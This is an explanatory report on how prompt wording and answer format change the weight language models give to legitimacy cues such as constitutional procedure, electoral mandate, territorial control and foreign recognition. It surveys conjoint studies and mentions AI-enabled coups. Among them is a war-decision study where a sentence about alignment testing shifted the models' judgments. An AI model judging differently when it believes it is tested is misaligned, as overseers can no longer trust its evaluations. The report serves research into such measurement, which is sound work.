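# How prompt wording and response format affect the weight language models give to signs of political legitimacy

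## What is a legitimacy cue weight, and how is it measured?

Political legitimacy is what separates a rightful government from people who merely hold power. When two people or bodies each claim to be the rightful government of a country, outsiders tend to consider whether each one took office under the constitution, won an election, controls the territory, and is treated as the government by other states. A stated fact of this kind is a legitimacy cue. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can read the same facts and give a verdict. A cue's weight is how far it moves that verdict on average, which an experimenter can measure by switching the facts on and off.

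Costa Rica once had a government for which the four facts conflicted. In January 1917 the Secretary of War, Federico Tinoco, used the army to overthrow President Alfredo González, on the ground that González was seeking re-election despite a constitutional limit. Tinoco then called an election, stood in it and won by some 61,000 votes to 259. In June a new constitution replaced the one of 1871. Tinoco ran the country for two years with no rival government on its soil. Twenty states recognised him, but the United States refused because he had taken power illegally, and Britain, France and Italy also refused. After his fall the restored government annulled his contracts, and Britain brought claims for a bank and an oil company that had dealt with him. William H. Taft, the American Chief Justice, was the sole arbitrator and held that Tinoco's regime had been a government. His reasoning is in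 the United Nations' *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923).

Suppose an experimenter gives these facts to a language model and asks it to rate the strength of Tinoco's claim to be the rightful government from 0 to 100. The model answers 50. That number alone doesn't show which fact produced it, so the experimenter asks again, changing the facts only so that the United States and its allies had recognised him as well. The model answers 55. In this one case, recognition added five points. A careful experimenter would invent the country, since Taft's award may well be in the model's training data. No published study seems to have estimated all four weights in language models this way, so the ratings in this section are invented for illustration.

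### Where the four cues come from

Territorial control is the legitimacy cue with the strongest basis in international law. Costa Rica argued that Tinoco could not have headed a real government because he had broken the constitution of 1871. Taft rejected this in his award because every revolution breaks the old constitution, so the argument would mean that no revolution could ever create a government. His test was whether the regime had established itself, with people under its rule accepting its control and no opposing force claiming to govern in its place. Roth (2015), in *Whither Democratic Legitimism?*, found that much the same rule was still the default ninety years later, under the name of effective control through internal processes. Lawyers based the rule on a presumption that a population would rather live with the local winner than with a foreign power that came to correct the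 result, not on a belief that the deserving side wins civil wars.

Whether an electoral mandate counts in that body of law is disputed. Roth agrees with the legal scholar Erika de Wet that customary law does not yet require a government to be democratic, but there are exceptions, and scholars disagree about how to read them. In Haiti (1991–94) and Sierra Leone (1997–98), the outside world sided against rulers who held effective power. Roth's explanation is that the population had so plainly repudiated them that nobody could presume its consent. This fits Côte d'Ivoire in 2010–11 less well, because Laurent Gbagbo lost the election there by only 54% to 46% and foreign intervention still enforced the result. Roth's answer is that the parties had agreed beforehand to accept an internationally backed ruling on who had won. The cue also has an older basis in political theory, in John Locke's view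 that nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it. An election result is about the closest thing to consent that fits into one line of a prompt.

Roth warns against confusing constitutional procedure with mandate. A constitution can keep an unelected elite in power, and sincere democrats have backed plainly unconstitutional acts, such as Boris Yeltsin's dispersal of the Russian legislature in 1993. In Honduras in 2009, an elected legislature removed an elected president. Both sides could claim a mandate, so the dispute was over procedure. The constitutional procedure cue is based in theory on legality, which the sociologist Max Weber counted among the main reasons people accept a ruler, along with tradition and personal charisma.

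Foreign recognition is an unusual cue because it is partly evidence about the other cues. For Taft, other states' refusal to recognise a regime usually suggested that it lacked independence and control. But the United States had refused because of how Tinoco came to power, so Taft wrote that its refusal "loses something of evidential weight" on the question of control. A government can also be recognised without controlling most of its territory. Many states continued to recognise Afghanistan's Rabbani government while the Taliban held most of the country. Recognition also has practical effects. When major states recognised Libya's rebels in 2011, the rebels gained access to Libyan state money in foreign banks.

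### Two senses of "legitimate"

A prompt that asks for the "legitimate" government can be read in either of two senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes as descriptive and normative. In the descriptive sense, which Weber used, a regime is legitimate if the people under it believe it has the right to rule. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if it meets some standard that justifies its power, and its subjects' beliefs do not settle the question. The official committee that later sought Tinoco's indictment used both senses in one passage, conceding that the country had applauded his election but condemning it as contrary to the most basic principles of political law.

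Even people who use the normative sense can give the cues very different weights. Thomas Hobbes saw no difference between effective and legitimate authority, provided the sovereign protected his subjects, so a model that reasoned like Hobbes would give nearly all the weight to control. Locke held that control without consent confers no right. International law adds another reading, since Taft was asking whether Tinoco's regime could bind the state of Costa Rica and said it was not for him to discuss the merits of American policy.

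In a test of stability, a shift in the weights between two wordings counts against the model only if both wordings express the same question. The weights should differ between a question about who governs and one about who ought to govern, so that difference is not a defect.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, uses "weight" strictly for a relation between a model's input and its output, and this report does the same. A weight describes what a model does with a fact. It doesn't show whether the model should do so, or what its reasons are.

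Interest in these weights comes largely from the fear of AI-assisted coups. Even dictators need soldiers and officials to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, warns that AI systems could replace these people. Such systems could include military robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no guidance on which comes first. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have, asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" a power grab needs and to refuse to help with an illegitimate one. The questions it lists for judging legitimacy concern process, accountability and transparency. They cover elections and constitutional limits but not who holds the territory or whom other states recognise.

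### The conjoint experiment

Historical cases are a poor source for measuring cue weights because the cues tend to occur together. Tinoco's coup lost him both constitutional procedure and American recognition, so his case can't show the separate effect of each loss. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) describes the same problem in ordinary survey experiments. If researchers change an immigrant's name, face and country of origin all at once, they can measure only the combined effect.

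A conjoint experiment avoids this problem by varying several attributes of a described case independently. Market researchers adopted the method in the 1970s to find out which product features buyers care about. Hainmueller and colleagues later gave it a basis for causal inference in political science. In one of their examples, they showed each of 311 online respondents six pairs of imaginary presidential candidates. The candidates differed in eight attributes, including religion, income, age and military service, and a computer drew the values at random. Respondents first picked one candidate from each pair (a forced choice), then rated each candidate from one to seven (a rating scale). Each combination of attribute values, here a candidate, is called a profile.

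The usual estimate of a weight is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For constitutional procedure the recipe goes like this. Fix the other three cues at some combination, say no mandate, control, no recognition. Take the model's answer with procedure present, take it again with procedure absent, and subtract. Do the same for every other combination of the remaining cues. Then average the differences. In symbols, adapted to a yes/no cue from Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*:

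$$\text{AMCE}_j = E_{A_{-j}}\left[\,\bar{Y}(1, A_{-j}) - \bar{Y}(0, A_{-j})\,\right]$$

Here $j$ is the cue under study and $A_{-j}$ is the set of values of all the other cues. With the other cues held at those values, $\bar{Y}(1, A_{-j})$ is the mean answer when cue $j$ is present, and $\bar{Y}(0, A_{-j})$ is the mean answer when it is absent. $E$ is the average over the values of the other cues, in whatever proportions the experimenter has chosen.

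If the experimenter varies the cues independently, there is a shortcut:

$$\text{AMCE}_j = E[\,Y \mid A_j = 1\,] - E[\,Y \mid A_j = 0\,]$$

A cue's weight is the mean answer over all profiles that have the cue minus the mean over all profiles that lack it. The other cues are equally common in both groups, so their effects cancel. An ordinary regression of the answers on the cues gives the same number as the cue's coefficient. The model need not add up points to reach its answers. Molitor and colleagues stress that the method relies on randomising the cues independently, whatever rule lies behind the answers. The same definition covers choices and ratings.

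Hainmueller and colleagues require that earlier tasks do not affect later answers and that the order in which profiles appears makes no difference. With people, researchers can check the data for both problems afterwards, or rule out carryover by giving each respondent a single task, which yields far fewer answers per person. With a language model, carryover is easy to avoid because each profile can go into a fresh conversation. The experimenter still has to shuffle the order of the facts within the prompt, or at least test whether it affects the answers.

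The AMCE also depends on the mixture of profiles in the experiment. Suppose a model adds 10 points for recognition when the claimant controls the territory and none when it does not. If half the profiles have control, the AMCE of recognition is 5. If the experimenter gives control to 80% of them, because most real governments have it, the AMCE is 8, even though the model is the same. Two studies can therefore report different weights because they showed different mixtures of cases, and a comparison of weights across prompts means little unless the mixture stays fixed. Hainmueller and colleagues count this as a strength as well as a weakness, since a researcher can choose a realistic mixture.

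Most conjoint work with language models uses them as stand-ins for human respondents. Chupilkin studies the models themselves, which is closer to what the four cues need. He told 20 models that they led a country and were deciding whether to start a war. He described the war by five attributes, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, each either low or high, which made 32 profiles. Each model rated every profile ten times, from 0 to 100, under two versions of the prompt, for a total of 12,800 judgments. Every combination appeared equally often, so each regression coefficient was the AMCE without any need for random draws. The subject was war, not rival governments, so his results don't give weights for the four cues, but the same design can be used to measure them almost unchanged.

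### A worked example

Four yes/no cues make 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 profiles, few enough to show a model all of them. Suppose the model follows a simple rule that starts every claimant at 20 points and adds 30 for constitutional procedure, 20 for an electoral mandate, 10 for territorial control and 5 for foreign recognition. The experimenter does not know the rule and sees only the ratings.

| Mandate | Control | Recognition | Rating without procedure | Rating with procedure |
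|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 20 | 50 |
| no | no | yes | 25 | 55 |
| no | yes | no | 30 | 60 |
| no | yes | yes | 35 | 65 |
| yes | no | no | 40 | 70 |
| yes | no | yes | 45 | 75 |
| yes | yes | no | 50 | 80 |
| yes | yes | yes | 55 | 85 |

The eight ratings without procedure average 37.5 and the eight with it average 67.5. The difference, 30, is the weight in the rule. Splitting the same sixteen ratings by each of the other cues recovers the other three weights. For mandate, the top four rows average 42.5 and the bottom four 62.5, so the weight is 20. Ratings average 57.5 with control and 47.5 without it, for a weight of 10, and 55 with recognition and 50 without it, for a weight of 5.

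In this simple example, every row shows the same gap of 30, so averaging doesn't change the result. With real models, the gap may differ from row to row, as in the recognition example above. Their answers to the same prompt can also vary from run to run, which is a reason to run each prompt more than once.

Tinoco scores 50 under this rule if the experimenter treats him as unrecognised and counts his election as a mandate. He scores 30 if an election that a dictator calls for himself doesn't count as a mandate. The choice can't be made from the weights, so the experimenter has to define "present" before the experiment starts. Different wordings of the same cue may change that definition without anyone noticing.

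A claimant whose only sign of legitimacy is constitutional procedure scores 50, the same as Tinoco. On a rating scale, the model can leave the two tied, whereas a forced choice would make it name one, which can alter the apparent weights.

### Level effects, structural effects and four tests of stability

Suppose the experimenter rewords the question and runs all sixteen profiles again. The ratings will probably change, and Chupilkin distinguishes two kinds of change. A level effect raises or lowers the answers as a whole. A structural effect changes which attributes influence the answers and their relative weights. He needed the distinction because adding one sentence to his war prompt produced both effects at once.

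In the worked example, a pure level effect would be a drop in the starting score from 20 to 10, which lowers every rating by ten points and leaves all four weights unchanged. A pure structural effect would be a swap of two weights, making procedure worth 10 and control worth 30. The rating of a deposed constitutional government whose only cue is procedure would then fall from 50 to 30, and that of a junta whose only cue is control of the country would rise from 30 to 50. The average rating over the sixteen profiles would still be 52.5, so anyone who tracked only the average would report that the rewording had no effect.

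How much agreement should count as stable depends on what one wants to claim, so it helps to have more than one standard. Four of them, from weakest to strictest:

1. **Same sign.** Each cue still pushes the rating in the same direction.
2. **Same ranking.** The cues also keep their order of importance, by the size of their weights.
3. **Same ratios.** The weights also keep their proportions, so that procedure still counts one and a half times as much as mandate.
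4. **Same size.** Each weight also keeps its value in points.

Each test includes the ones before it. For the example, the table shows some possible results of a rewording, with the weights listed in the order procedure, mandate, control, recognition.

| What the rewording does | Start | Weights | Average rating | Strictest test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original) | 20 | 30, 20, 10, 5 | 52.5 | – |
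| Lowers every answer | 10 | 30, 20, 10, 5 | 42.5 | same size |
| Halves every weight | 20 | 15, 10, 5, 2.5 | 36.25 | same ratios |
| Shifts weight towards procedure | 20 | 36, 16, 8, 5 | 52.5 | same ranking |
| Swaps procedure and control | 20 | 10, 20, 30, 5 | 52.5 | same sign |
| Turns recognition into a minus | 20 | 30, 20, 10, −5 | 47.5 | none |

In the row with halved weights, the top profile drops from 85 to 52.5, but the cues matter in the same proportions as before. The model may be using a narrower range of the scale. Chupilkin had the same problem when his models' answers bunched near zero under one of the two prompts, which shrank every raw weight. He standardised the answers within each model and prompt, rescaling them to the same mean and spread before comparing weights. This removes uniform shrinkage but leaves real changes in proportion visible. By the definitions used here,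 uniform shrinkage fails the test of size but is not a structural effect.

*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) shows how much results on the weak and strict tests can differ. In the study, five language models imitated the human respondents of six published conjoint studies, 13 experimental setups in all, and the models' AMCEs were compared with the human ones. This comparison also used graded standards, from shared direction through overall pattern to magnitude. The models usually got the direction right for about 70% of attribute values or more, which was the threshold set in advance. But the typical error in magnitude was often larger than 0.05, or five percentage points in the probability of being chosen, which is about the size of the median effect in well-known conjoint studies. The study compares models with people,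 while the question here is whether a model's results stay consistent after a rewording, but it suggests that matching signs are weak evidence of matching sizes.

Measurement error complicates the stricter tests. If recognition is worth 5 points, give or take 3, and procedure is worth 30, then procedure counts between about four and fifteen times as much as recognition, and almost any second estimate of that ratio will look compatible with the first. Rankings are also unreliable when two weights are close, because chance alone can swap them. A study that reports a changed ranking therefore has to show that the original gap between the two weights was larger than the measurement error.

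The weakest test, which checks only the sign of a weight, is enough to tell whether a model counts an unconstitutional seizure of power against a claimant. Measuring how a model trades one cue against others requires the ratios between their weights. Under the original rule, procedure alone exactly balances mandate and control together, at 50 points each. When the weights change to 36, 16, 8 and 5, the ranking stays the same, but the claimant with procedure alone leads by 56 to 44.

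## Has anyone measured these weights in language models, and what was checked?

Apparently nobody has measured these weights in language models. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv and one of the wider web, all on 6 December 2026, found no study that varies the four cues independently and presents the resulting cases to a language model. Such a study may still exist, because three searches are not many and they did not cover news sites or forums.

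The closest studies cover one or two cues at a time. Some researchers have tested how models interpret "legitimacy", which is relevant to procedure and mandate. Others have asked models about real rulers, or varied which foreign power backs a proposal. Territorial control has received the least attention. None of these studies measures a cue's weight in the strict sense, but they show how models react to similar facts and how easily those reactions change.

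### Procedure and mandate

In 2026, Peter Stanley used structured probes to test which of two ideas of legitimacy several leading models would use. In the first, a government is legitimate because its authority comes down through an unbroken line of legal institutions. In the second, it must be able to justify its power to the people under it as political equals. When Stanley defined the idea he wanted, the models could describe it and reason with it. When he left "legitimacy" undefined, they frequently treated legal validity as necessary but not enough for full legitimacy, which also required something such as participation, rights or a justification to the people governed.

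If a model scored claimants in the same way, its weights would be hard to read from averages. Suppose an electoral mandate adds 40 points when the claimant also took office lawfully, and nothing when the claimant did not. The AMCE of mandate is then 20, the same as in the worked example, where a mandate adds 20 points to every claimant. The experimenter has to look at the individual rows to tell whether a model treats procedure as a precondition or as one good thing among several. Stanley's probes don't establish that models score cases like this, since a model's account of a concept can differ from its judgments about particular governments.

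*Constitutional Drift*, a closely related study of two leading models, puts more emphasis on elections. It covers the Westminster system, the form of parliamentary government that many countries adopted from Britain. The study used ordinary questions, questions that tested knowledge of the system, and requests that ruled out certain framings. The models answered the knowledge questions well. But when an ordinary question left "democracy", "legitimacy" or "authority" undefined, they defaulted to a republican account based on popular sovereignty, enumerated rights and electoral mandate. They also judged a presidential veto and a governor's power to withhold assent differently, although the two serve much the same function. Their explanations were accurate once the request ruled out the republican framing.

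This could matter a good deal for coding the cues. A prime minister who takes over from a party colleague between elections has fully complied with the constitution, but whether she has a mandate depends on whether that requires a vote for her personally or for the parliament that supports her. A model with the republican default may rate her lower on mandate even when the prompt's writer didn't intend that.

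The two sets of probes suggest that when a prompt leaves "legitimate" undefined, the question being answered depends on how the model interprets the word, so two prompts that both use it without a definition may not pose the same question. Neither set tests robustness, because adding a definition changes the question.

*Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) is the main source of evidence on how models weigh mandate when they judge particular people. The researchers took 39 questions from established opinion surveys and put them to eight models about the leader of each of 197 states. The questions included whether the model approved of the leader and whether the leader could get things done. The researchers rescaled the answers to a range of −1 to 1 and used the V-Dem Institute's classification of regimes to sort the leaders into democratic and authoritarian.

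In English, all eight models gave democratic leaders a higher average score, by between 0.14 and 0.24. In Mandarin all eight still did, but in six of them the gap shrank. DeepSeek V3's fell from 0.18 to 0.05 and that of Ministral-8B, a small European model, from 0.19 to 0.04. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok 3 Beta went slightly the other way. Mandarin also raised the average score of authoritarian leaders in every model and of democratic leaders in six. So the change of language had both a level effect and a structural one. The preference for democratic leaders passes the test of sign and, for most of the models, fails the test of size. (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok refused so often that their figures deserve less trust.)

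The countries these leaders run differ in wealth, alliances, press coverage and much else besides how their leaders came to power, so the gap does not isolate the weight of an electoral mandate. Approving of a leader is also different from thinking that the leader has a right to rule.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also used two other measures. The first was the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire with 30 statements that people with authoritarian attitudes tend to agree with. On a scale from 1 to 6, average scores ranged from 1.89 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in English to 3.86 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in Mandarin. The highest score is close to the human average from the 1950s. For the second measure, the researchers asked models to name a role model for each of 222 nationalities. Of the political figures the models named, about 36% were authoritarian when the request was in English and 42% when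 it was in Mandarin. The researchers did reword this question. Defining "role model" clearly as someone who does good lowered the authoritarian share without removing it, while using synonyms left it about the same or raised it. Their explanation is that models often take "role model" to mean a historically important person.

*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian tendencies in language models, criticises both kinds of measure. It describes the F-scale as an early, contested instrument that later ones have largely replaced. It also objects that questions about leaders and role models pick up a model's associations with famous people, which may have little to do with how authoritarian the model's output is. In the benchmark's own tests, a simple authoritarian system prompt (the standing text an operator puts before the conversation) greatly strengthened authoritarian tendencies in 15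 of 17 models.

### Foreign recognition

*Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports an experiment, though on policies rather than governments. Chupilkin gave four models short descriptions of two policies, a shared digital customs platform and a shared platform for reporting cyber incidents, and asked them to score each from 0 to 100. Each description stayed the same except for the foreign power supporting the policy, which was the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. He ran each combination of model, policy and backer ten times, then repeated the experiment, asking for a short justification along with the score.

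The table shows the average number of points the two policies lost when their backer was China or Russia instead of the United States.

| Model | China, score only | China, with justification | Russia, score only | Russia, with justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 17.3 | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 17.5 | 18.1 | 15.1 | 22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.1 | 15.8 | 48.8 | 32.8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.4 | 13.3 | 4.2 | 27.0 |

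European backing made almost no difference compared with American backing. Asking for a justification barely changed GPT-5's penalties but cut Gemini's penalty for Chinese backing by more than half. When DeepSeek gave only a number, neither of its penalties was distinguishable from zero, so an auditor would have called it neutral between the four powers. When it also had to give a justification, it scored Russian-backed policies 27 points lower than American-backed ones. Its scores also fell across the board, by about 10 points for American-backed policies and 33 for Russian-backed ones, so the request produced both a level effect and a structural effect.

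Claude's penalty for China was larger than its penalty for Russia without a justification, and smaller with one. This reversal may not mean much, because the original gap was only 2.4 points and Chupilkin found it statistically insignificant.

Claude Sonnet's penalty for Russian support differed greatly between the two policies. It was 1 point for the customs platform and about 29 for the cyber platform, which average to the 15.1 in the table. If Chupilkin had used only the customs platform, he would have found that Russian support had almost no effect on Claude's answers. GPT-5's penalties were much the same for both policies. The mix of cases therefore matters as much here as it does for an AMCE, and more for some models than for others.

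In their justifications, the models tended to treat American or European support as a sign that a policy was credible and workable. They linked Chinese or Russian support to surveillance, data security and ulterior motives. This resembles how Taft treated recognition in the Tinoco case, as evidence about something else. Chupilkin is cautious about these justifications, since a model's explanation may not give the real reason for its score.

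This result may not fully carry over to recognition. Supporting a customs platform is very different from recognising a government, and every policy in the experiment had a backer, so it measures the effect of who supports a policy, not whether anyone does. Still, it suggests that experimenters should name the powers that recognise a government. "Several major powers recognise her government" leaves the model to infer which powers, and if that inference changes with the wording, the weight of recognition may change too, perhaps even its sign.

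### Taking power and holding territory

None of these experiments on models varies who controls the territory. The closest, *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), is about shifts in power. It measured how often each of 24 models, half American and half Chinese, refused a user's requests for help. In a third of the 576 main requests, the user would gain power without taking it from anyone. In another third, someone else would lose power and the user would gain none. In the rest, which the paper calls power grabbing, the user would take power from someone else. Another 192 requests served as controls; they shift no power, but models tend to refuse them for other reasons.

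On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power, 14.5% of requests to take it away from others, and 23.6% of power grabs, which combine the two. The order was the same for all 24 models. The refusal rate for power grabs was 6 points higher than the sum of the other two rates, 17.6%. Models seem to react to the combination as well as to its parts, and an experiment on rival claimants should check whether its cues interact in the same way. Refusal also rose with the number of people who stood to lose, from 13.8% for power grabs against an individual to 41.3% for those against a whole society.

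The odds of refusal also depended on who was asking, and roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. The researchers also described some users as newcomers, some as established and some as already dominant. This is the closest the study comes to examining who actually holds power. When the researchers pooled the three kinds of power request, each step from newcomer to established to dominant raised the odds of refusal by about a third, but they could not detect the effect in any one kind.

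The effects of nationality were small and differed from what Chupilkin's results might lead a reader to expect. Models were more willing to help someone weaken a target on the American side than one on the Chinese side, although average refusal rates for the two sides never differed by more than 1.7 percentage points. They also refused requests more often when either the user or the target came from China or one of its allies. A country's name can evidently help or hurt, depending on the task.

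Martorell and colleagues wrote requests that never say how power is to change hands, a detail that matters a great deal for legitimacy. This gives a cleaner measure of bias because no refusal can be a reaction to the means, but the same request could describe a planned coup or a planned election campaign. The study also measured refusals to help, which are different from judgments about a claim to power. The models' average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35%, and models that often refused power requests also often refused the control requests, which points to a general difference in caution. In the terms used here, much of the variation between models is a level effect.

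*Out-Competing Rivals* (De Bruin, Levy and colleagues, 2025) reports a conjoint experiment on how people judge actual rivals for power. It surveyed nearly 2,400 people in 54 Colombian municipalities where at least two armed groups were present. Respondents compared pairs of armed-group profiles that differed in five attributes. For each pair, they made a forced choice of which group was worse and also rated how negatively they saw each one. The table gives selected AMCEs, where a minus means a less negative judgment.

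| Change in the armed group | Change in probability of "worse" | Change in negative rating |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes with little violence instead of a lot | −0.131 | −0.262 |
| Provides roads instead of very few services | −0.100 | −0.178 |
| Provides medicine instead of very few services | −0.082 | −0.138 |
| Settles disputes instead of providing very few services | −0.071 | −0.152 |
| Consults local leaders instead of ignoring the community | −0.060 | −0.142 |
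| Makes rules that reflect local traditions instead of ignoring the community | −0.051 | −0.100 |
| Has support from community members instead of few people | −0.011 | −0.054 |
| Is left-wing instead of taking no position | +0.018 | −0.017 |

People gave broadly the same weights in both formats, with the exceptions among the small effects. The columns are in different units, so the sizes of the effects can't be compared directly, but their order and proportions can. Limiting violence comes first in both columns and providing roads second. Limiting violence counts 1.3 times as much as providing roads in the forced choice and 1.5 times as much in the rating. Medicine drops from third place in the forced choice to fifth in the rating, but the three attributes around it are so close that measurement error could explain the drop. Only the ideology effect in the last row changes sign. It is indistinguishable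 from zero in the rating, and in the forced choice it doesn't survive a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

De Bruin and colleagues also ran most of the checks that survey researchers expect. They tested whether earlier comparisons affected later ones and whether it mattered which group came first, and they re-estimated the effects without people who gave every group the same rating. None of these checks involved rewording the questions.

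None of the five attributes is one of the four cues. Popular support is the closest to a mandate, and it had one of the smallest effects. The weights for armed groups may also not apply to governments, even among the same respondents. Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes in the American Political Science Review* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that armed groups won considerable goodwill by offering services, while states often struggle to win support through aid.

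### Which studies checked what

The next table covers ten studies of language models' own judgments. Six appear above, and the other four are on related subjects: Chupilkin's war experiment; *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), which asks models to choose between options as part of a larger writing task; *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026); and *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which estimates from a model's choices what it would pay for a feature.

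This list of ten studies comes from keyword searches, not a systematic review, and the counts below apply only to these ten. It leaves out work that uses models to imitate human respondents. An entry means the researchers varied something of that kind in at least part of the study. A dash means no such check was found, though the researchers may have run one.

| Study | Wording | Answer format | Role or task | Decoding settings | Model version |
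|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley | "legitimacy" defined or not | – | – | – | – |
| *Constitutional Drift* | framings free or forbidden | – | – | – | – |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | role-model question; two languages | 6 or 7 points | Grok's system prompts | – | Grok, three months apart |
| *AuAu* | – | – | authoritarian system prompt | – | – |
| Chupilkin, endorsements | – | with or without justification | – | – | – |
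| Martorell and colleagues | eight languages | – | human or AI user | – | – |
| Chupilkin, war | – | – | sentence about alignment testing | – | – |
| *LLMs Contain Multitudes* | – | – | four writing tasks | – | – |
| *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* | nine prompt templates | – | – | temperature | – |
| *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* | paraphrases | – | – | – | – |

Six of the ten studies have an entry in the wording column, but only three reword the same question within one language: the hotel study, the willingness-to-pay study and, for its role-model question, *Democratic or Authoritarian?*. Of the other three, Stanley's probes and *Constitutional Drift* change what the model has to answer, and PowerBench translates its requests.

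Two of the ten studies changed the answer format, but neither compared a forced choice with a rating scale, as the Colombian researchers did with people. Five varied the role or the task, though PowerBench changed the user's identity rather than the model's. Decoding settings and model version were each varied in one study.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues have entries in four of the five columns, more than anyone else, but their checks cover different parts of the study. They tested the seven-point scale on the F-scale questionnaire, where it made no significant difference, and the rewording on the role-model part of the study. They also used the questionnaire to compare Grok versions in a small case study. The leader scores, which bear most directly on who should govern, come from a single run of one wording in each language.

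Chupilkin ran every combination ten times, which shows how much a model's answers vary under one prompt but not how they would change under another. Changing the prompt can also affect the results. When researchers in the willingness-to-pay study swapped the order of the two options, most of the estimates stayed similar, but the effect of a view on GPT-4o's choices went from statistically insignificant to significant.

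### Why the checks are few

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues made more than 150,000 calls to the models. They cite their budget as the reason they ran the leader and role-model questions only once and tested only two languages. They kept their prompts uniform for consistency and control, and they accept that uniform prompts may not reflect the variety of real conversations.

Chupilkin kept his endorsement experiment small because he wanted to establish that the effect existed and what shape it had before estimating it precisely. He says his estimates reflect how he prompted the models and are not "stable attributes of the models", and he calls for larger audits that vary formats, languages and model versions. Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning because researchers usually measure bias in answers that bypass deliberation. They also sent each request once to each model,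 under a single system prompt.

The cost argument is much weaker for a study of the four cues. Running each of the sixteen profiles ten times under every combination of five wordings, three roles and two temperatures would take 4,800 ratings per model, compared with the 20,664 requests each model answered in PowerBench.

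## Do paraphrases, names and languages change the weights?

"Who is the legitimate government?", "Who holds power lawfully?", "Who is in charge?" and "Whose orders should be followed?" can call for different cues, though an experimenter with two rival claimants might treat them as variants of one prompt. Territorial control almost settles who is in charge. Who holds power lawfully depends on constitutional procedure, and the question excludes a deposed president in exile, who holds no power but may have the law on her side. Whose orders to follow depends on who is asking, since a soldier in the capital and a bank abroad have different duties and risks. Only "legitimate" leaves the choice of cues open, and in Stanley's probes the models then supplied a reading that the prompt had not asked for.

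### When a rewording is a new question

One way to tell whether two wordings are paraphrases is to check whether a well-informed person could answer them differently without contradicting herself. In 1918 a Costa Rican lawyer could have said that Tinoco was in charge but did not hold power lawfully. Who is in charge and who holds power lawfully are therefore different questions, and a model that gave the cues the same weights for both would be making a mistake. "Which of these two is the rightful government?" and "Of these two, which one is the rightful government?" are true paraphrases, so any shift in the weights beyond chance counts against the model.

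Published tests of wording often mix the two. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 disputed issues and then changed the prompts in several ways. The table applies the test to three of their pairs.

| First wording | Second wording | Same question? |
|---|---|---|
| Was Russia justified in attacking Ukraine in 2022? | Was Russia unjustified in attacking Ukraine in 2022? | Yes, with the answers reversed |
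| Who owns Crimea? | Who should own Crimea? | No, the second asks what would be right |
| Are the Palestinians entitled to their land? | Are the Israelis entitled to their land? | No, a person can say yes to both |

Contrasting questions like those in the first and third rows changed a model's stance 27 times across all models and issues. Some of those changes may be correct because the questions ask different things.

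Labels are harder to classify because swapping one for another can change the procedure cue as well as the tone. If the army arrests a president and a general takes over, "The general came to power in a coup" indicates that he broke the constitution, while "The general came to power in a transfer of power" leaves that open. To measure the label alone, the experimenter has to describe the event fully in both versions (the army arrested the president, and parliament never voted) and change only the label. Any difference in the model's answers is then the weight of the label. This won't work where the label is in dispute, as in Honduras in 2009, when the legislature removed the president.

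The wording of an absent cue matters too. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, a hotel without an eco-certificate had no line about certification on its card. A researcher studying recognition could likewise omit the line, or could write "No foreign government has recognised her." If the line is missing, the model may guess whether she has been recognised, whereas the sentence reports a refusal. The two designs may therefore give different weights, even though both would call the cue "recognition".

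### Where the weights held

The hotel experiment is the best evidence that weights can stay stable when a prompt is paraphrased. Twelve models each had to recommend one of five invented hotels to a traveller. A computer independently drew each hotel's guest rating, number of reviews, date of the latest review, price, chain membership and eco-certificate, and whether its management replied to reviews. Nine templates varied the wording of the request and the description of the assistant. Each model received 336 sets of hotels in each template.

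Averaged over the models, a rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 raised a hotel's chance of being chosen by 31.6 percentage points, and a price of $249 instead of $129 lowered it by 30.0 points. The standard deviation across the nine templates was 1.5 points for the rating weight, 1.1 for the price weight, and at most 1.5 for any other attribute's weight.

Even that small variation may be mostly chance. The 95% interval for the rating weight runs from 30.9 to 32.4, which implies a standard error of about 0.36. Each template had a ninth of the data, so its standard error is about three times as large, or 1.1 points. Even if all nine templates had the same effect, their weights would therefore show a standard deviation of about 1.1. The price weight varied by exactly that much. The rating weight varied slightly more, but with only nine templates the excess could also be chance.

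The experiment was sensitive enough to detect a change in the weights when the question itself changed. The customer was a business traveller, a family on a budget or a couple who cared about sustainability. The eco-certificate was worth $65 a night when the models chose for the couple and $37 when they chose for the family. The weights should differ here, because a change of customer is a new question by the test above.

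The result is less reassuring for small weights. Belonging to a chain lowered a hotel's chances by only 1.8 points, and the standard error for each template is about one point, so a single template could easily show the opposite sign. The weights for rating and price are also so close in size that chance could swap their order. If foreign recognition were worth two points, an experiment of this size couldn't establish whether its sign was stable across wordings. The stability figures also describe the panel as a whole, so individual models may vary more.

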